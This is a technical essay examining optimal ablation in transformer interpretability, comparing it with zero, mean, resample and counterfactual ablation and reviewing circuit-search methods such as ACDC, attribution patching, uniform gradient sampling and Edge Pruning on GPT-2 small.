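With a single number in place of a vector, the argument goes as follows. Let A(x) be the component's activation, and let the network's output be m(x) · A(x) + b(x), where m(x) and b(x) come from the rest of the network. Replacing A(x) with a changes the output by m(x) · (a − A(x)). If m is statistically independent of A, the average squared error is

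(average of m²) × (average of (a − A)²)

and the second factor equals (a − mean)² plus the variance of A. Changing a affects only the term (a − mean)², which is zero when a is the mean.

A further condition, which is easy to overlook, is that m and A are independent. Suppose A is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, and m is 3 when A is +1 and 1 when A is −1. Replacing A with its mean, 0, gives an average squared error of 5. The best constant is 0.8, with an error of 1.8, because mistakes on the +1 prompts count nine times as much. Something like this could easily happen in a transformer, because an attention head copies forward a share of what earlier components wrote, and both the share and those components' outputs depend on the prompt.

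Because the loss is KL divergence rather than squared error, the mean isn't guaranteed to be the best constant even when the computation is linear. In the earlier example, a head output 6 for Mary and 4 for John equally often, and its mean, 5, was the optimal constant because the two cases were symmetrical. If 90% of the prompts had Mary as the answer, the mean would be 5.8 and the optimal constant about 5.69. The difference hardly matters in practice, since the gap would be about 0.150 with the mean and 0.146 with the optimal constant.

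Nonlinearity can have a much larger effect. In the two-valued example, the mean falls where the network's response is most extreme, so the loss is 1.98 instead of 0.37. Li and Janson argue that most later computation is highly nonlinear, so the mean could be an arbitrarily poor choice. They present optimal ablation as a generalization of mean ablation, in which the best guess is the one that damages the output least.

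### Whether the smallest loss measures removal

The theorem is hard to dispute, since it amounts to the fact that an average can't be lower than the minimum of the numbers averaged. It would hold for any function and any loss. Li and Janson also claim that the excess, Δ − Δ_opt, is "*entirely* caused by spoofing", but the theorem alone doesn't establish the cause.

Their reason is the same one behind "at best", that missing information about the prompt can't explain a difference between two total ablations. The two-valued example supports this, because there one can calculate how much deletion raises the loss without referring to any replacement value.

 

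The step from "not missing information about the prompt" to "spoofing" is questionable because it assumes that an ablation can do harm in only those two ways. If a component outputs the same vector on every prompt and all later computation depends on that vector, replacing it with zeros may ruin the predictions. The optimal constant is the vector itself, so Δ_opt is 0 and the component counts as unimportant. There was no information about the prompt to delete, so Li and Janson's scheme must classify all the harm from zero ablation as spoofing. It would be at least as natural to attribute that harm to the removal of a vector the network depends on.

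Li and Janson's experiments follow the same principle. Each prompt begins with a padding token whose activations are identical across all prompts, and attention heads may attend to that position when no other token stands out. Li and Janson leave these activations unchanged in their zero and optimal ablations, reasoning that they are part of the network's structure and don't distinguish one prompt from another. This fits their aim of measuring what a component conveys about the prompt. Zero ablation may be better for the different question of which parts the network needs in order to run at all.

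This is close to the view of Miller and colleagues, who treat the choice of ablation as part of the task's definition. Minimizing the loss determines the replacement value only after the researcher has chosen a dataset. For example, a constant fitted to IOI sentences can make names more likely on every prompt, which would probably hurt predictions on ordinary web text wherever the next word isn't a name.

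A total ablation removes all of a component's prompt-specific information at once, but Li and Janson suggest extensions for narrower tests. To test whether all of a component's relevant information lies along certain directions, one can keep the activation along those directions and replace the rest with a fitted constant. To test whether a component sorts prompts into a few classes, one can fit several constants and use whichever works best on each prompt.

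In the two-valued example, the constants +1 and −1 would bring the loss to zero, which fits the hypothesis that the component makes a two-way distinction. But choosing the better constant for each prompt restores information about the prompt, so the procedure is no longer a total ablation. Its low loss supports a claim about what the component represents but doesn't imply that the network can do without it.

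Li and Janson are more cautious about the foundations of optimal ablation in their appendix than in the main text. In the main text, they call it the "unique" answer to their question and, "in a certain sense", a canonical way to measure importance. In the appendix, they concede that they have no entirely precise definition of importance. They describe it loosely as a summary of a component's many causal effects on performance, and accept that there may be no rigorous way to show that one summary is the correct one. They also acknowledge that some spoofing can remain, especially when a component normally conveys strong and exact information, because there may then be no value that works as a compromise between prompts.

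These statements are compatible because a question can have a unique answer without being the right question to ask about importance. Li and Janson can't prove that theirs is the right one. They rely partly on the conceptual argument and partly on how useful the measure is in applications.

The conceptual argument seems strongest for a single component whose best replacement makes the network hedge, as −0.5 does in the example. In that case, the smallest loss is a good estimate of how much the missing information helped the network. The argument is weaker if the constant lowers the loss in some other way, for instance by triggering a computation that the network doesn't normally use for the task. The definition of a* doesn't distinguish between these cases, and the optimizer has many more ways to find such an effect in a circuit test, because it fits constants for all the removed components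 together.

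## Fitting the constants while searching for the circuit

Li and Janson fit each constant with gradient descent, starting at the component's mean over the task's prompts. At each step they run the ablated network on a small batch of prompts, measure the KL divergence from the full network's predictions, and shift the constant slightly in the direction that reduces the divergence. The network's weights and the activations at the padding token that opens every prompt stay fixed.

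Gradient descent follows the local slope, so it can settle on a value that is better than its neighbours but not the best. The measured gap would then be somewhat higher than Δ_opt. Li and Janson claim only that their constants give a much lower loss than using zero or the mean, not that they reach the exact minimum.

Fitting the constant is simple enough for one component, but in a circuit test nearly every component needs one, and the circuit keeps changing while the search runs.

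### One constant per component, position or edge

An experimenter could fit one constant per component, one for each token position, or one for each of the component's outgoing edges.

When Li and Janson ablate a single component, they fit a separate constant at each position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one shared constant for all later positions. They do this because IOI prompts differ in length. If only one prompt reaches the last position, the mean there is just that prompt's own activation.

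In their circuit experiments, they fit one constant per component and repeat it at every position after the padding token. They call this a conservative choice because it gives the optimizer fewer numbers to adjust. It also suits ordinary text better, since the word at a given position has no fixed role there, unlike in an IOI template, where the fifth word may always be a name. The constant starts at a mean that leaves out the early positions, where activations can be unusual.

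Giving each edge its own constant would still be a total ablation, because the constants would not depend on the prompt. But a component would then send different values to different receivers, which never happens when the network runs normally, and Li and Janson suspect that this could add to what the network can compute. Using a single constant per component also keeps ablating a component equivalent to ablating all its outgoing edges.

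The number of fitted values depends on the size of each component's output. An attention head first computes a vector of 64 numbers, which a fixed matrix then expands to the 768 numbers of the residual stream. Li and Janson fit the 64 numbers, because a constant with 768 free numbers could point in directions that the head can never write to. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and one input node, so the total is

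144 × 64 + 12 × 768 + 768 = 19,200

The other two options need many more numbers.

| One constant for each | Numbers to fit in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| component | 19,200 |
| component and position, for 15 positions | 288,000 |
| edge | about 4.1 million |

Mueller and colleagues give GPT-2 small's size as 117 million parameters, or about 6,100 for every fitted number. The constants are therefore a tiny addition to the network, but they might still overfit a narrow task.

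### Why the constants depend on the circuit

Suppose a later block adds the outputs of components A and B, and gives a neutral prediction only when the sum is 4. A normally outputs about 2 and B about 3. If we remove only A, its best constant is about 1, because B still outputs about 3. If we remove only B, its best constant is about 2. If we remove both and keep these constants, the sum is about 3 and the prediction is no longer neutral. An optimizer therefore has to fit the constants together, and refit them whenever the circuit changes.

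This is a problem for search algorithms that evaluate many candidate circuits. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the main algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, starts with the whole network and works backward from the output. At each node, it removes the incoming edges one at a time and restores an edge only if removing it raises Δ by at least a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, ACDC would leave out an edge whose removal raised Δ from 0.0500 to 0.0504.

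The procedure is greedy, so its result can depend on the order in which it tests edges. If two edges carry the same information, ACDC may remove the first one it tests, because the second still supplies that information, and then keep the second.

ACDC has to measure Δ after every trial removal. Zeros, means and activations from another prompt are available before the search starts, but optimal ablation would require fitting new constants for each trial. Li and Janson use 10,000 batches to fit the constants for one finished circuit, so doing the same for each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would take about 325 million batches.

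Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effect of every edge at once. As Mueller and colleagues define it, the estimate for an edge from u to v is

(u's normal output − its replacement value) × (slope of the score with respect to v's input)

If replacing u changes its output by 2 and the slope is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. A single backward pass gives all the slopes, and the edges with the largest estimates form the circuit. The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly between the two values. It is also computed with all the other edges intact, so it can't account for a constant whose best value depends on which other edges are removed.

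ACDC and attribution patching therefore cannot search for the circuit with the lowest Δ_opt. When Li and Janson compare algorithms under optimal ablation, they search for both algorithms' circuits with counterfactual ablation and fit the constants only afterward. This favors algorithms that can fit constants during the search.

### Masks and constants in pruning

Pruning, which shrinks a network by removing parts of it, had already used both fitted constants and gradual removal. The pruning methods that Li and Janson cite as a precedent replace a block's output A(x) with γ · A(x) + β, so only the trained constant β remains once γ reaches zero.

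A later method for masking parts of an input came close to optimal ablation by fitting one substitute to a whole dataset. But it also trained a small extra model that used each input's activations to select which ones to mask. The choice of mask therefore carried information about the input, so this wasn't a total ablation.

Circuit searches owe more to pruning for the masks than for the constants. A mask assigns each part a number between 0, for removed, and 1, for intact. The difficulty is that the size of a network is a count, which jumps when a part disappears, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, solved this with random gates. They multiply each weight by a gate and draw the gate's value as follows:

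1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Pass it through an S-shaped curve, whose position is a trainable parameter. Moving the curve makes high or low values more likely.
3. Stretch the result from the range 0 to 1 to the slightly wider range −0.1 to 1.1.
4. Set anything below 0 to 0, and anything above 1 to 1.

With the curve in its middle position and the illustrative settings, random numbers of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give gates of 0, 0.5 and 1. Roughly half of all draws land exactly on 0 or 1, so the network often runs with parts completely removed. The rest fall in between, where the loss has a slope. The probability that a gate is above zero has a simple formula, and summing these probabilities over all gates gives the circuit's expected size, which gradient descent can reduce.

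This is the HardConcrete distribution. Louizos and colleagues applied it to weights and trained the weights at the same time. For circuits, researchers freeze the weights and train only the mask. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tested a mask over heads and MLP blocks, using KL divergence as the loss and replacing masked activations with activations from other prompts instead of zeros. Li and Janson then put HardConcrete masks on edges and used this version as a baseline for their own algorithm.

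### Uniform gradient sampling

The paper's algorithm, uniform gradient sampling, gives every edge a probability θ of belonging to the circuit. The probabilities all start at about 0.73, because random starting values led to worse circuits. The aim is to push each probability toward 0 or 1.

Each edge also has a coefficient α, which sets how much of the original activation it carries in a particular run:

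value on the edge = α · A(x) + (1 − α) · a

The edge is intact when its coefficient α is 1 and fully ablated when α is 0. Training the coefficients directly would be simpler, but Li and Janson expect many of them to settle at intermediate values, which would leave those edges neither in the circuit nor out of it.

They instead consider random circuits, in which each edge stays with its own probability θ. Raising an edge's θ is worthwhile if including the edge lowers the average loss by more than it adds to the size penalty. Testing this directly would mean comparing runs with and without each of the 32,491 edges. Li and Janson found that they got poor estimates when they ran only a few random circuits and judged each edge by the losses of the circuits that contained it, since most of the variation in loss comes from the other edges.

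With partial ablation, a single run can estimate the effect of an edge. Suppose that, with everything else fixed, the loss is 0.4 · (1 − α)², where α is 1 when the edge is intact and 0 when it is gone. The slope, −0.8 · (1 − α), rises steadily from −0.8 at α = 0 to 0 at α = 1. If α is equally likely to take any value in between, the average slope is −0.4, which equals the change in loss from restoring the edge. The same holds for any smooth curve, because adding up the slope along the way gives the total change. The slope at one random α is therefore an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of the edge's effect.

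The edge would seem not to matter if we judged it by the slope at the intact network. The same is true of any edge when the loss is the KL divergence from the network's own predictions, because that loss is at its minimum at the intact network, so its slope there is zero. Attribution patching from the intact network therefore needs a different score, and Mueller and colleagues use the logit difference.

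Backpropagation computes the slopes for all edges in one pass, so the algorithm can give many edges partial coefficients at once. For each run, it draws an edge's coefficient by the following rule, where w = θ(1 − θ).

| Coefficient | Probability | At θ = 0.73 | At θ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| random value between 0 and 1 | w | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1 | θ − w/2 | 0.63 | 0.985 |
| 0 | 1 − θ − w/2 | 0.17 | 0.005 |

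The average coefficient is always θ. Edges get partial coefficients most often when they are undecided, and rarely when θ is close to 0 or 1. A partial coefficient gives information about its own edge but disturbs the measurements for all the others. Li and Janson derive the form of w from a rough calculation that weighs these effects. A more elaborate version that also accounted for how noisy each edge's slopes were gave no improvement.

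One training step then goes as follows:

1. Take five prompts and make twelve copies of each, for a batch of 60. Draw a fresh set of coefficients for every copy.
2. Set an edge's coefficient to 0 if no path of active edges connects it to both the input and the output.
3. Run the partially ablated network on every copy and compute the divergence from the full network's predictions.
4. For each edge, average the slope over the copies in which its coefficient was partial.
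5. Add the slope of the size penalty. This is λ for every edge, plus an extra amount if few of the other edges at its two nodes seem likely to stay.
6. Raise θ if the sum is negative and lower it if the sum is positive.

Suppose λ is 0.001 and the extra amount is negligible. If restoring an edge lowers the loss by 0.003 on average, the sum is −0.002 and θ rises. If restoring it lowers the loss by only 0.0004, the sum is +0.0006 and θ falls.

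After training, every edge with a probability above 0.5 goes into the circuit. Li and Janson report that nearly all the probabilities end up close to 0 or 1, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

The main approximation is that partial coefficients on other edges don't distort an edge's own slope much. Li and Janson expect this to hold if few edges are partial at once. But about a fifth of the edges are partial at the start, roughly 6,400 in GPT-2 small, which doesn't seem few. The number falls as the probabilities approach 0 or 1, so the estimates probably improve toward the end. The argument doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds the best circuit, so the algorithm has to be judged by the circuits it finds.

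HardConcrete masks also give slopes at partial coefficients, and Li and Janson suspect this is why the masks work. But their partial values aren't uniformly distributed. In the example above, if the partial values for an edge averaged 0.8 instead of 0.5, the average slope would be −0.16, less than half the true effect. Li and Janson found that HardConcrete training also left many edges undecided after 10,000 batches.

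### Fitting the constants during the search

Because every run uses a different random circuit, the same gradient descent can adjust the constants along with the probabilities. It uses a smaller step size for the constants (0.002) than for the probabilities (0.01 to 0.15). The constants only have to keep up as the range of likely circuits narrows, and don't have to be optimal for each candidate.

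Li and Janson update a constant only through edges whose coefficient is exactly 0. Suppose a component's output averages 10, and the later computation gives a neutral prediction when it receives 4, so the best constant for full replacement is 4. On an edge with a coefficient of one half, the later computation receives half the original value plus half the constant, which averages 4 only if the constant is −2. If partial edges also contributed updates, they would pull the constant toward values that work well in a mixture but are poor full replacements.

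When the search ends, Li and Janson discard these constants. They then fit new ones for each finished circuit, starting again from the means and training for another 10,000 batches. They do the same for circuits from ACDC and attribution patching, so that no circuit has an advantage from constants fitted during its search. Refitting also makes sense because the constants from the search were fitted to a changing mixture of circuits.

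### How well the search works

The search algorithm also works with any other replacement values. It then trains the probabilities in the same way but doesn't fit the constants. Researchers can therefore compare it with other search algorithms under the same ablation.

Under counterfactual ablation on IOI, uniform gradient sampling found a circuit with 385 edges, or 1.2% of the total, and a Δ of 0.220. Li and Janson report that this is 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable Δ, which must have had about 800. The Δ of 0.220 was 48% lower than that of the best ACDC circuit of similar size. The algorithm also found the best trade-off between size and loss on both IOI and Greater-Than under mean, resample and optimal ablation.

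The result under counterfactual ablation is the cleanest comparison with ACDC, because both algorithms searched and were scored under the same ablation. It supports the paper's search algorithm but doesn't show whether fitted constants are better replacement values.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar search, developed at about the same time. Edge Pruning puts HardConcrete masks on edges. Partial mask values mix the normal activation with one from a counterfactual prompt, so there are no constants to fit.

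Edge Pruning also controls the circuit's size differently. Li and Janson set a penalty per edge and accept whatever size results. Edge Pruning sets a target for the share of edges to remove, raises it steadily during training, and adjusts the penalty to keep the mask close to that target. Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble reaching very small circuits with masks on edges alone, so they added a mask on nodes, which can remove all of a node's outgoing edges at once. At the end, a threshold turns the masks into a definite circuit.

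On a version of IOI with many sentence templates, Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. This test compared it only with ACDC and attribution patching, not with uniform gradient sampling. Li and Janson compared Edge Pruning with their own HardConcrete baseline, on IOI with counterfactual ablation and on Greater-Than with resample ablation. Edge Pruning did no better, so they left it out of their main results.

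Masks on edges use a lot of memory because each component receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store those outputs separately instead of keeping one running sum. Bhaskar and colleagues spread the work over several GPUs to run Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges. They found circuits that matched the model's performance with about 0.04% of its edges. Mueller and colleagues, working with a single 80-gigabyte GPU, couldn't run uniform gradient sampling on their larger models, even one prompt at a time.

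### Matching the model or the right answer

Both the constants and the circuit depend on which loss the optimizer minimizes. A circuit can achieve a lower loss than the full network if the loss measures error against the correct answers, but not if it measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full network's.

Suppose the full network gives the right name a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.2, and replacing one component with a constant raises the right name's probability to 0.9. The loss on the right answer, −ln(probability), falls from 0.223 to 0.105, so an optimizer minimizing that loss would favour the replacement. But the KL divergence between the full network's output and the altered one rises from 0 to 0.044, so an optimizer minimizing the divergence would keep the component or try another constant.

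Li and Janson suggest that a model might contain such a component because doing slightly worse on one task may help it do better on other text. A loss on the right answers is more of a concern when the constants are fitted, because the optimizer can improve the answers by adjusting the constants as well as by dropping edges. The KL loss removes that incentive, although a constant can still lower the KL loss by making up for something the circuit lacks.

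Li and Janson also consider using a larger model's predictions as a better estimate of the right answers. This might work for a small model such as GPT-2, but researchers studying the largest available model would have no better model to compare it with. A circuit could still outperform the model under study.

When Mueller and colleagues included optimal ablation in their benchmark, MIB, they instead fitted the vectors before searching for the circuit. They fitted each component's vector to minimize the loss on the right answers, with the rest of the network intact. Like Li and Janson, they started from the mean, but they trained for at most 1,000 steps and ended early if the loss on validation prompts stopped improving. They then used the fitted vectors as replacement values for attribution patching.

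They fitted the vectors in advance because fitting them jointly with the mask would have taken too much computing time. This makes a search with ACDC or attribution patching possible but brings back the problem with A and B, whose separately fitted constants of 1 and 2 gave the wrong sum. Fitting may also have produced vectors that make the model better at the task than it normally is. MIB therefore tests a variant of Li and Janson's method that takes less computing, with a different loss and no joint fitting. Even this version was too slow for the larger models, and Mueller and colleagues report results only for GPT-2 small, the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 and a small model trained to contain a known circuit.

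## Evidence that fitted constants remove off-distribution artifacts

Whether optimal ablation removes or creates off-distribution artifacts depends on what "off-distribution" means, and researchers use the term in at least three senses. Creating them might seem more likely, because a fitted constant is often a value that its component never produces.

### Unnatural values, unnatural combinations and abnormal effects

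In the earlier example, a head outputs 6 when the right name is Mary and 4 when it is John. An unnatural value is one that the component never produces, such as 0 or 5 for this head. An unnatural combination is a set of activations that never occur together, even if each is natural on its own. If resampling puts a 4 on a prompt about Mary, other components may still encode "Mary", a combination that never occurs when the network runs normally. An abnormal effect is a response in later computation that normal text doesn't produce. Replacing the head's output with 0 gave a logit difference of −11, five times as large as any the network normally gives.

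These problems don't always occur together. The value 5 is unnatural but leaves the network sensibly undecided between the names, while 4 is a natural value that makes it confidently wrong on a Mary prompt.

Optimal ablation targets only the abnormal effects that show up in the predictions. The KL loss doesn't penalize unnatural values or combinations, or a strange reaction in the middle layers if the final probabilities are still right.

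Li and Janson defend this by arguing, as mentioned earlier, that unnatural combinations are nearly unavoidable inside a network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove something similar for patching. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Their general proof covers every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Patching mixes activations in the same way when it replaces one component's output and keeps the others, so natural values can still form unnatural combinations.

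Grant and colleagues also measured the problem for three common techniques:

- adding the average difference between two groups of prompts to an activation
- rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes them as sums of a few features
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction in activation space and swaps the activations along it between prompts

In all three cases, the altered activations differed from the natural ones more than the natural ones differed from each other. Ablation constants were not among the cases tested.

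Still, one argument for using values that the network really produces is that later layers were trained on them. Grant and colleagues call an unnatural activation harmless if later computation ignores the difference, and pernicious if, for instance, it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations. In their small example, the activation is a list of four numbers, and a later unit adds the first two, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result only if it is positive. The result is zero or negative on every natural activation, so the unit stays inactive. An experimenter adds the average difference between class A and class B to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0), which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, and this alone changes the decision to class A, so the experiment produces the expected answer through a unit that natural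 class A inputs never activate.

The last number, −0.5, is unnatural because that position is always 0 or 1 on natural inputs. If the altered activation is first moved back to a mixture of natural class A activations, the silent unit stays silent. So restricting activations to natural or near-natural values can prevent some abnormal effects that checking the final answer would miss.

Grant and colleagues stress that the same unnatural activation may be harmless to one claim and damaging to another. If the claim is only that changing an activation can control the output, it hardly matters which pathway carries the change. But a circuit is usually supposed to describe how the network normally produces a behaviour, so a hidden pathway is a serious problem.

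### Removing single components on IOI

Li and Janson removed GPT-2 small's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time and measured Δ on IOI prompts using six ablation methods. Counterfactual mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over the partner prompts.

| Ablation | Average Δ | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual gaps |
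|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation was expected to beat the first four methods, because the minimality theorem covers them all, but the size of the difference is informative. For the median component, optimizing the constant removed two-thirds of the gap under mean ablation. It would have removed little if mean ablation mostly measured the loss of information about the prompt. It removed almost nine-tenths of the gap under zero ablation, though some of that may come from restoring a fixed vector that the network relies on.

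The comparison with counterfactual ablation is more informative because the theorem doesn't cover that method. For the median component, the optimal ablation gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual gap, but the average optimal gap is only 12% of the average counterfactual gap.

An invented example with ten components shows how this can happen. Nine have a counterfactual gap of 0.001 and an optimal gap of 0.0009. The tenth has a counterfactual gap of 0.3 and an optimal gap of 0.03. The median ratio of optimal to counterfactual gap is 90%. But the average counterfactual gap is 0.0309 and the average optimal gap is 0.0038, a ratio of 12%, because the tenth component makes up most of both averages.

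The published figures imply a similar pattern, in which optimal and counterfactual ablation mostly agree about components that barely matter but disagree greatly about those that counterfactual ablation rates as important. For half of the components, the gap under optimal ablation is at least 88.9% of the gap under counterfactual ablation. Given the average optimal gap, that half can account for at most about 13% of the total counterfactual gap. The rest comes from components whose gaps are much smaller under optimal ablation.

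Li and Janson would attribute the disagreement to spoofing, which is plausible. An IOI partner prompt has three random names, so an ablated component supplies those names while the rest of the network still carries the original ones. A constant fitted to thousands of prompts can't favour any one prompt's names. But the gap would be just as low if the constant compensated for the missing component, for example by pushing later layers into a helpful computation that they don't normally perform.

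In their conference slides, Li and Janson argue that counterfactual ablation removes less information than optimal ablation but still gives a higher loss, so most of that loss must come from spoofing. This is a better argument than the comparison with zero or mean ablation, because counterfactual ablation should have had the lower loss if only the removed information mattered. The argument assumes that the fitted constant only avoids disrupting the model and doesn't lower the loss in some other way.

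Rank correlations measure whether two methods put the components in the same order of importance, whatever the sizes of the gaps. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best earlier measure of missing information where good partner prompts exist, so they treat optimal ablation's correlation of 0.907 with it as evidence for optimal ablation. Optimal ablation does reproduce the counterfactual order noticeably better than the other methods, and without hand-made pairs. But a rank correlation over all 156 components weights the order of the unimportant ones as heavily as that of the important ones. And if most of the counterfactual gap is spoofing, as argued in the slides, it's not clear that the counterfactual ranking is the right standard.

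### Whole circuits

Li and Janson searched for circuits separately under each ablation method and compared the best circuits of the same size. At 1,000 edges, about 3% of the network, the IOI circuit found with optimal ablation had a loss (Δ) 32% lower than the one found with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. The advantage was larger for smaller circuits. Optimal ablation also gave the lowest losses on Greater-Than.

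The improvement over mean ablation is more impressive because the theorem doesn't guarantee it when each component uses the same constant at nearly all token positions.

The four searches could choose different edges, so each percentage reflects both the circuit and its replacement values. The improvement may come partly from the constants themselves and partly from better constants helping the search find a better circuit. Optimal ablation is also the only one of the four methods that sets its replacement values by minimizing the loss used as the score.

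Li and Janson conclude that optimal ablation measures more accurately how much small parts of the model can explain. Their results show that some small subsets of the edges, with suitable constants on the other edges, come much closer to reproducing the full network's predictions than earlier tests suggested. Showing that the method is more accurate would also require an independent check on which circuits are good.

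### Comparison with the hand-found circuits

The closest thing to such a check is Li and Janson's comparison of each hand-found circuit with the best circuits from their search. In the table, the optimal-ablation row compares circuits of equal size. In the other row, the search's circuits did much better despite having fewer edges.

| Ablation | How far the search's circuit lowered Δ on IOI | On Greater-Than |
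|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 29% | 42% |
| Mean, resample and counterfactual | 84–85% | 70–84% |

Under the older methods, the hand-found IOI circuit has more than six times the loss of a smaller circuit from the search. Under optimal ablation, it has 1.4 times the loss of the best circuit of its size. Li and Janson take this as support for their method. People chose the hand-found circuits after carefully studying how the model does the task, so the circuits probably contain the important parts. Their high loss under the older methods probably comes from something else, such as harm from the replacement values.

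But a more lenient measure would also bring the hand-found circuits closer to the best ones. Suppose a hand-found circuit has a Δ of 0.60 under mean ablation and the best circuit has 0.10, which is 83% lower. If fitted constants reduce the hand-found circuit's Δ to 0.14 and leave the best circuit's at 0.10, the best circuit's is only 29% lower. The hand-found circuit's drop of 0.46 could come from removing the damage done by badly chosen means, or from the constants partly making up for edges that the circuit wrongly leaves out.

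The older methods also favour circuits found by the search over those found by hand. Because the replacement values are fixed, the search can choose edges that suit them. For example, it might keep an edge mainly because its normal signal offsets the harm done by a poor mean somewhere else. The hand-found circuit was not chosen this way. Optimal ablation fits constants to whichever circuit is under test, including the hand-found one, which makes the comparison more even. This partly supports Li and Janson, since a circuit shouldn't score worse for failing to offset harm that the test itself caused. It also means the difference would probably have narrowed somewhat even if the hand-found circuits were mediocre.

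The hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard. Wang and colleagues assessed theirs by the logit difference between two names, using template-specific averages as replacement values, whereas Δ also counts every other word the model might have predicted. This change of metric may explain some of the circuits' poor results under the older methods. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges in the same circuit, its median score was well over 100%, which suggests that the circuit is not a complete account of the model.

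A more discriminating test would remove a group of heads with a well-established role from the hand-found circuit, then fit new constants. If the loss rose sharply, the constants would not be compensating for missing mechanisms. Li and Janson's control uses random circuits, which is a much easier test to pass.

### Causal tracing and the attention lens

Two further applications give some evidence about the replacement values outside IOI and Greater-Than.

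Causal tracing is used to look for where a model recalls a fact. The experimenter takes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", damages the embeddings of the subject, and then restores one component or a few neighbouring layers to their normal output. The effect is the share of the lost probability on "Paris" that this restores. The standard method damages the embeddings with random noise, whereas Li and Janson replaced them with a fitted constant. They compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL, fitting the constants on 60% of the prompts and testing on the rest.

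Restoring five attention layers at the last token had a peak effect of 42.6% with fitted constants (for layers 30 to 34) and 20.2% with noise. In windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average effect was 1.7% with constants and 7.0% with noise. The constants therefore gave a much sharper contrast between the layers that mattered and those that didn't. They also removed more of the fact, lowering the model's probability for the right answer from 30.6% to 8.7%, compared with 12.3% with noise.

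The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Li and Janson fitted a separate constant for each restored component to minimize the loss after restoration. The effect is calculated from that same loss, so some large effects are to be expected. The fitting doesn't as easily explain why the effects for the middle layers were close to zero. That result is consistent with the idea that noise spreads small effects across many layers by disturbing them all. But nobody has independently established which layers recall the fact, so the sharper map may not be more accurate.

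The second application is the optimal constant attention lens. A lens uses a model's intermediate activations to estimate its final prediction. This one keeps the model's own later MLP blocks but replaces the output of every later attention layer, at the last token, with a fitted constant, so no further information can reach the last token from earlier tokens. If the prediction is still close to the full model's, the information had already reached the last token by the layer where the replacement starts. In GPT-2 XL, the loss dropped below 0.01 at around layer 35. The usual alternative, the tuned lens, fits a linear map from the intermediate activation to the final one, and its loss never got that low.

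Li and Janson then disturbed the intermediate activation by removing or shifting it along random directions and along directions that mattered to the lens, and by resampling part of it. They checked whether disturbances that changed the full model's prediction a lot also changed the lens's prediction a lot, and whether both predictions moved in the same direction. The constant-based lens did better than the tuned lens on both measures at all layers, and the results were similar for every kind of disturbance.

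The lens's responses to disturbances are some of the best evidence that fitted constants leave later computation working normally. If the constants had pushed the MLP blocks into an unusual state, the altered model would probably respond differently from the original when something else changed. A low loss on undisturbed text couldn't show whether this had happened. However, the tuned lens discards the later layers altogether, while the lens with fitted constants keeps their MLP blocks, which may be enough to explain its better responses. Li and Janson compared prediction losses with versions that used means or resampling in place of fitted constants, but they tested responses to disturbances only against the tuned lens. Running those tests with mean-ablated attention would show how much the fitting itself contributed.

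### Measuring how unnatural a replacement value is

Li and Janson don't report how far the fitted constants lie from the activations that their components normally produce, which would be an obvious check. Each constant starts at a mean and stays within the space that its head can write to, which rules out some very strange values, but nothing else keeps the constants near natural activations.

Distance from the mean alone might not show whether a replacement value is off-distribution. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, records a component's activations on ordinary inputs and computes their mean and spread. It then flags any patched activation whose Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which accounts for the data varying more in some directions than in others, is above 2. The component's mean is always at distance 0, so this check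 would never flag mean ablation. For the head that outputs only 4 or 6, the value 5 would count as normal.

The distance also grows with the number of dimensions. If a head's 64 numbers follow a bell-shaped distribution, a typical natural activation is at a distance of about 8 from the mean, so with the formula as given, a threshold of 2 would flag nearly all of the head's natural activations. Nearest-neighbour distances avoid both problems because they compare a value with actual activations.

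In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to models with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal behaviour doesn't change, but altered activations can switch them on. Liu and Chen turned the pathways off again to identify exactly which interventions had depended on them. Among the interventions that gave the intended answer, they tested whether distance from natural activations could identify those that had used a hidden pathway.

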